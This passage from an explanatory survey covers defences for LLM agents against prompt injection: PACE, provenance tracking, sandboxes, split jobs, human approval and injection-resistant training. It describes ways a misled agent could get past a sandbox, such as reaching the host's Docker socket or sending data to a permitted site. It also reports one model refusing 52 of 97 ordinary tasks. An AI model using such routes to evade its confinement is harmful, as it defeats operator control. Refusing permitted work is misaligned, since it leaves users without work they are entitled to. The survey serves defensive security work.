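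*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) preserves most of the agent's ability to complete tasks by letting it plan as usual and checking each call just before it runs. PACE traces which untrusted or secret material could have influenced the call, and separately checks the call's effects against permissions derived from the user's request. Across eight benchmarks, an agent using PACE completed at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. PACE had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14.

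Most of PACE's security gain came from checking effects against the request, which is closer to the rule of U ∩ A ∩ T than to CaMeL's labels. The tested version, unlike the one covered by the proofs, could restore a call that the tracing had blocked if the user's request authorized the call. This helps the agent finish tasks but can reopen a path that is assumed closed in the proofs. An attack that adapted to PACE's responses failed on all 30 targets, though 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10 percent.

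### Sandboxes and service sockets

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, regardless of the model's output. It helps against the install scripts in earlier incidents, which checks on the model's tool calls would not have detected. But its rules usually don't take the user's task into account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email will also let a misled agent email a secret.

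Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several options for Claude Code, from a sandbox around individual shell commands to a separate virtual machine. The built-in sandbox restricts which files commands can use and sends their network traffic through a filter. Anthropic warns that the filter checks the traffic's destination but not its contents, so permitting a broad site such as GitHub may let an agent send data there.

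The same documentation warns about local service sockets, which programs on one machine use to communicate with each other. Docker, for example, has a background service that creates and runs containers with administrator-level power over the machine. If a confined agent can reach that service's socket, it can use Docker to do things the sandbox prevents it from doing directly. Docker then becomes a confused deputy, unless the operator meant to give the agent control of the machine. Docker's *Advanced configurations* gives a similar warning and advises people to share the socket only if they fully trust the code the agent is working with.

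People open these sockets for ordinary reasons. Nx, the build tool whose packages attackers compromised in 2025, uses sockets to communicate with its background process and plugins, and its documentation explains how to permit them in the sandboxes for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. The risk depends on the program at the other end. A process started inside the sandbox has the same limits as the agent, but one the developer started earlier outside the sandbox may have access to everything in the developer's account.

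A sandbox's settings can force a user to grant more access than a task needs. According to Apache Magpie, signing a code change from inside Claude Code's sandbox requires connecting to the socket of the program that holds the signing key. On Linux, the sandbox can't allow that socket alone, so the user has to either allow all sockets or run the signing command outside the sandbox. The second option is narrower because it exempts only one command.

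Operators also need to confirm that the sandbox is working. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation describes socket blocking on Linux as an optional component that users install separately. According to a version from May, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code would by default show a warning and run commands without it. A person at the keyboard might notice the warning, but an agent working overnight would have more access than its operator intended. Operators can change this setting so that work stops if the sandbox fails to start.

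A better way to let an agent use containers is to give it its own container service. Docker says its newer sandboxes do this, so an agent can install packages and run containers without touching the host machine. This removes the route through the host's Docker service, but it leaves any passwords and project files inside the sandbox exposed and routes through remote services open. For example, OpenAI's package mirror gave confined agents a way to the internet, so the repairs had to cover indirect access.

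### Agents that propose and jobs that act

Build systems can keep the model and the useful permissions in separate jobs. An agent that sorts incoming issues, for example, needs to read them and choose labels, but another program can apply the labels:

```
job 1 (has the model, can only read):
    read the issue
    write the proposed labels to a file

job 2 (has no model, can only change labels):
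    discard anything not on the project's list of labels
    apply up to three labels to the issue that started the workflow
```

The second job takes the issue number from the event that started the workflow, so a misled agent can't label a different issue. At worst, it can choose the wrong labels. Quarkslab's tool that takes no patient number also gets its safety from removing a choice from the model.

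The separation fails if the second job runs anything the first job supplied. Cline's issue agent had no permission to publish, but it shared a cache with the job that had that permission. The file of proposals must therefore contain only data for the second job to read and check, with no code or configuration for it to execute.

How much the file can express also matters. In Google's Gemini CLI workflow, the agent could leak secrets by writing them into an issue. A secret can fit in a written reply but not in a choice from a fixed list of labels, so the first job should hold as few secrets as possible. It will normally still need access to the model, but a separate service can hold the key for that.

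This design suits actions that software can describe and check in a few fields, such as a label, a refund or a restart. It is less helpful when the agent proposes a code change, because software can't tell a good change from a harmful one by checking it against a short list. The second job can open a pull request, but someone has to read it.

### Human approval

A person may know things that no policy records, such as that a supplier rarely changes its bank account. *Authorization Architectures* recommends asking for approval before payments, deletions, external messages, permission changes and software releases, but not before low-risk reading. Hartman's broker similarly approves low-risk requests automatically, sends moderate ones to a person as a notification, and requires an immediate decision and a second login factor for the most dangerous ones.

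Approval is a useful check only if the request gives the user enough information to judge it. In the invoice example, a prompt asking whether the finance agent may use the payment tool would look routine. A better prompt would show the payee and the amount, and state that the request came from an email while the user's task was to summarize invoices. This requires provenance tracking, because the software can show a request's source only if it has recorded it.

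Software can also verify that the approval happened. CaMeLoT can reject a plan that disconnects a computer from the network before a security team has approved the disconnection. In a test, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules about the order of events that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds, not how the two compare in general.

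There is little evidence from agent systems for the usual objection to approval prompts, which is that people stop reading them after seeing too many (approval fatigue). SafeDep observes that developers accept folder-trust prompts without reading them, but it gives no error rate. *Authorization Architectures* warns that frequent prompts lead to mechanical approval and to broad "remember my approval" settings, but it offers no measurements and calls the right frequency an unresolved research question. Docker and Anthropic both promote sandboxes partly as a way to reduce prompts, which shows that users dislike the interruptions but not that they approve harmful requests.

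The concern is still reasonable. If a developer sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the harmful one will appear about once every 20 working days, among 999 that deserved approval. Researchers could measure how often people catch harmful requests by mixing known examples into ordinary work and varying the number of prompts.

Until such results exist, approval is safest when reserved for the few actions that software has already identified as unusual or irreversible. Anthropic's deployment guidance describes one version of this, in which Claude Code analyses each shell command and asks for explicit approval of any that would modify system files or open sensitive folders. The user sees fewer prompts but depends on the analysis to recognize dangerous commands.

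### Can training make models less confusable?

Developers can also train a model to give the user's instructions priority over text it reads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which regards models as inherently confusable, doubts that this can ever be a complete solution. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

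The best case for training comes from the undefended models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent test:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, of 949 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and completed the most tasks, so its security did not come from being unable to use the tools. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may well have come from that, since it completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks. The comparison shows that a large improvement is possible without any outside check, but it does not isolate the effect of training against injection, because the models differ in many other ways.

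Fable 5's result is harder to interpret. The paper reports that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That is hard to reconcile with a completion rate of 69.1 percent unless the refusals come from a different configuration. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the well-known benchmark with attacks and became more cautious. If so, it might resist fewer attacks in an unfamiliar office system.

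Zero successes in 949 attacks does not refute the NCSC either, because the true success rate for this kind of attack could still be as high as 0.4 percent, or one in 250. That rate might be acceptable for an agent that sorts public articles but not for one that can move a company's money. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers in large tests have broken every leading model tested.

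*Authorization Architectures* takes a position between the two. It regards training as a useful first filter that reduces how often other controls have to act, but not as a replacement for them. The paper adds that training rewards a model for satisfying a measurable goal, which may differ from what its users have authorized. The NCSC's advice to limit the damage with ordinary software is compatible with this. The disagreement is about how much risk remains after training, and that depends on what the agent can do.

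### What each design has to trust

All of these designs move trust from one place to another. The invoice example shows where it ends up.

| Design | What the operator has to trust | The invoice payment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the helper | The user's identity, the written limits of the task, and that no route avoids the check | Refused, because the task covers only reading | A payment within the limits to the wrong person |
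| Provenance tracking | The interpreter, the source labels, the policies and any endorsements | Never enters the plan | A false bill that the user asked the agent to pay |
| Sandbox | The operating system, the settings and every service within reach | Goes ahead if the agent can reach the payment service | Misuse of a permitted service |
| Separate job | The second job's code and the limits on what it accepts | Impossible if no payment job accepts proposals from this task | A harmful proposal that meets the limits |
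| Human approval | That the prompt shows the relevant facts and the person reads them | Stopped if the person notices the request's source | Routine approval of an unusual request |
| Trained model | The model's response to wording that nobody has tested | Probably refused by the best models | A wording that works |

Combining designs helps most when they rely on different components. For example, a token check and provenance tracking may both run inside the agent runtime, so a call that reaches the payment tool by another route would avoid both. A check at the payment service would still apply to that call, and a sandbox might have blocked the route.

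A broad request can weaken several designs at once. If the user had asked the agent to "deal with the invoices", the written limits might reasonably include payments. The helper's check would then allow the payment, the plan could contain it, and a separate payment job could accept it. A list of approved payees could still stop a payment to a stranger's account, but if the false invoice used a real supplier's name and account, only the model or a person could catch it.
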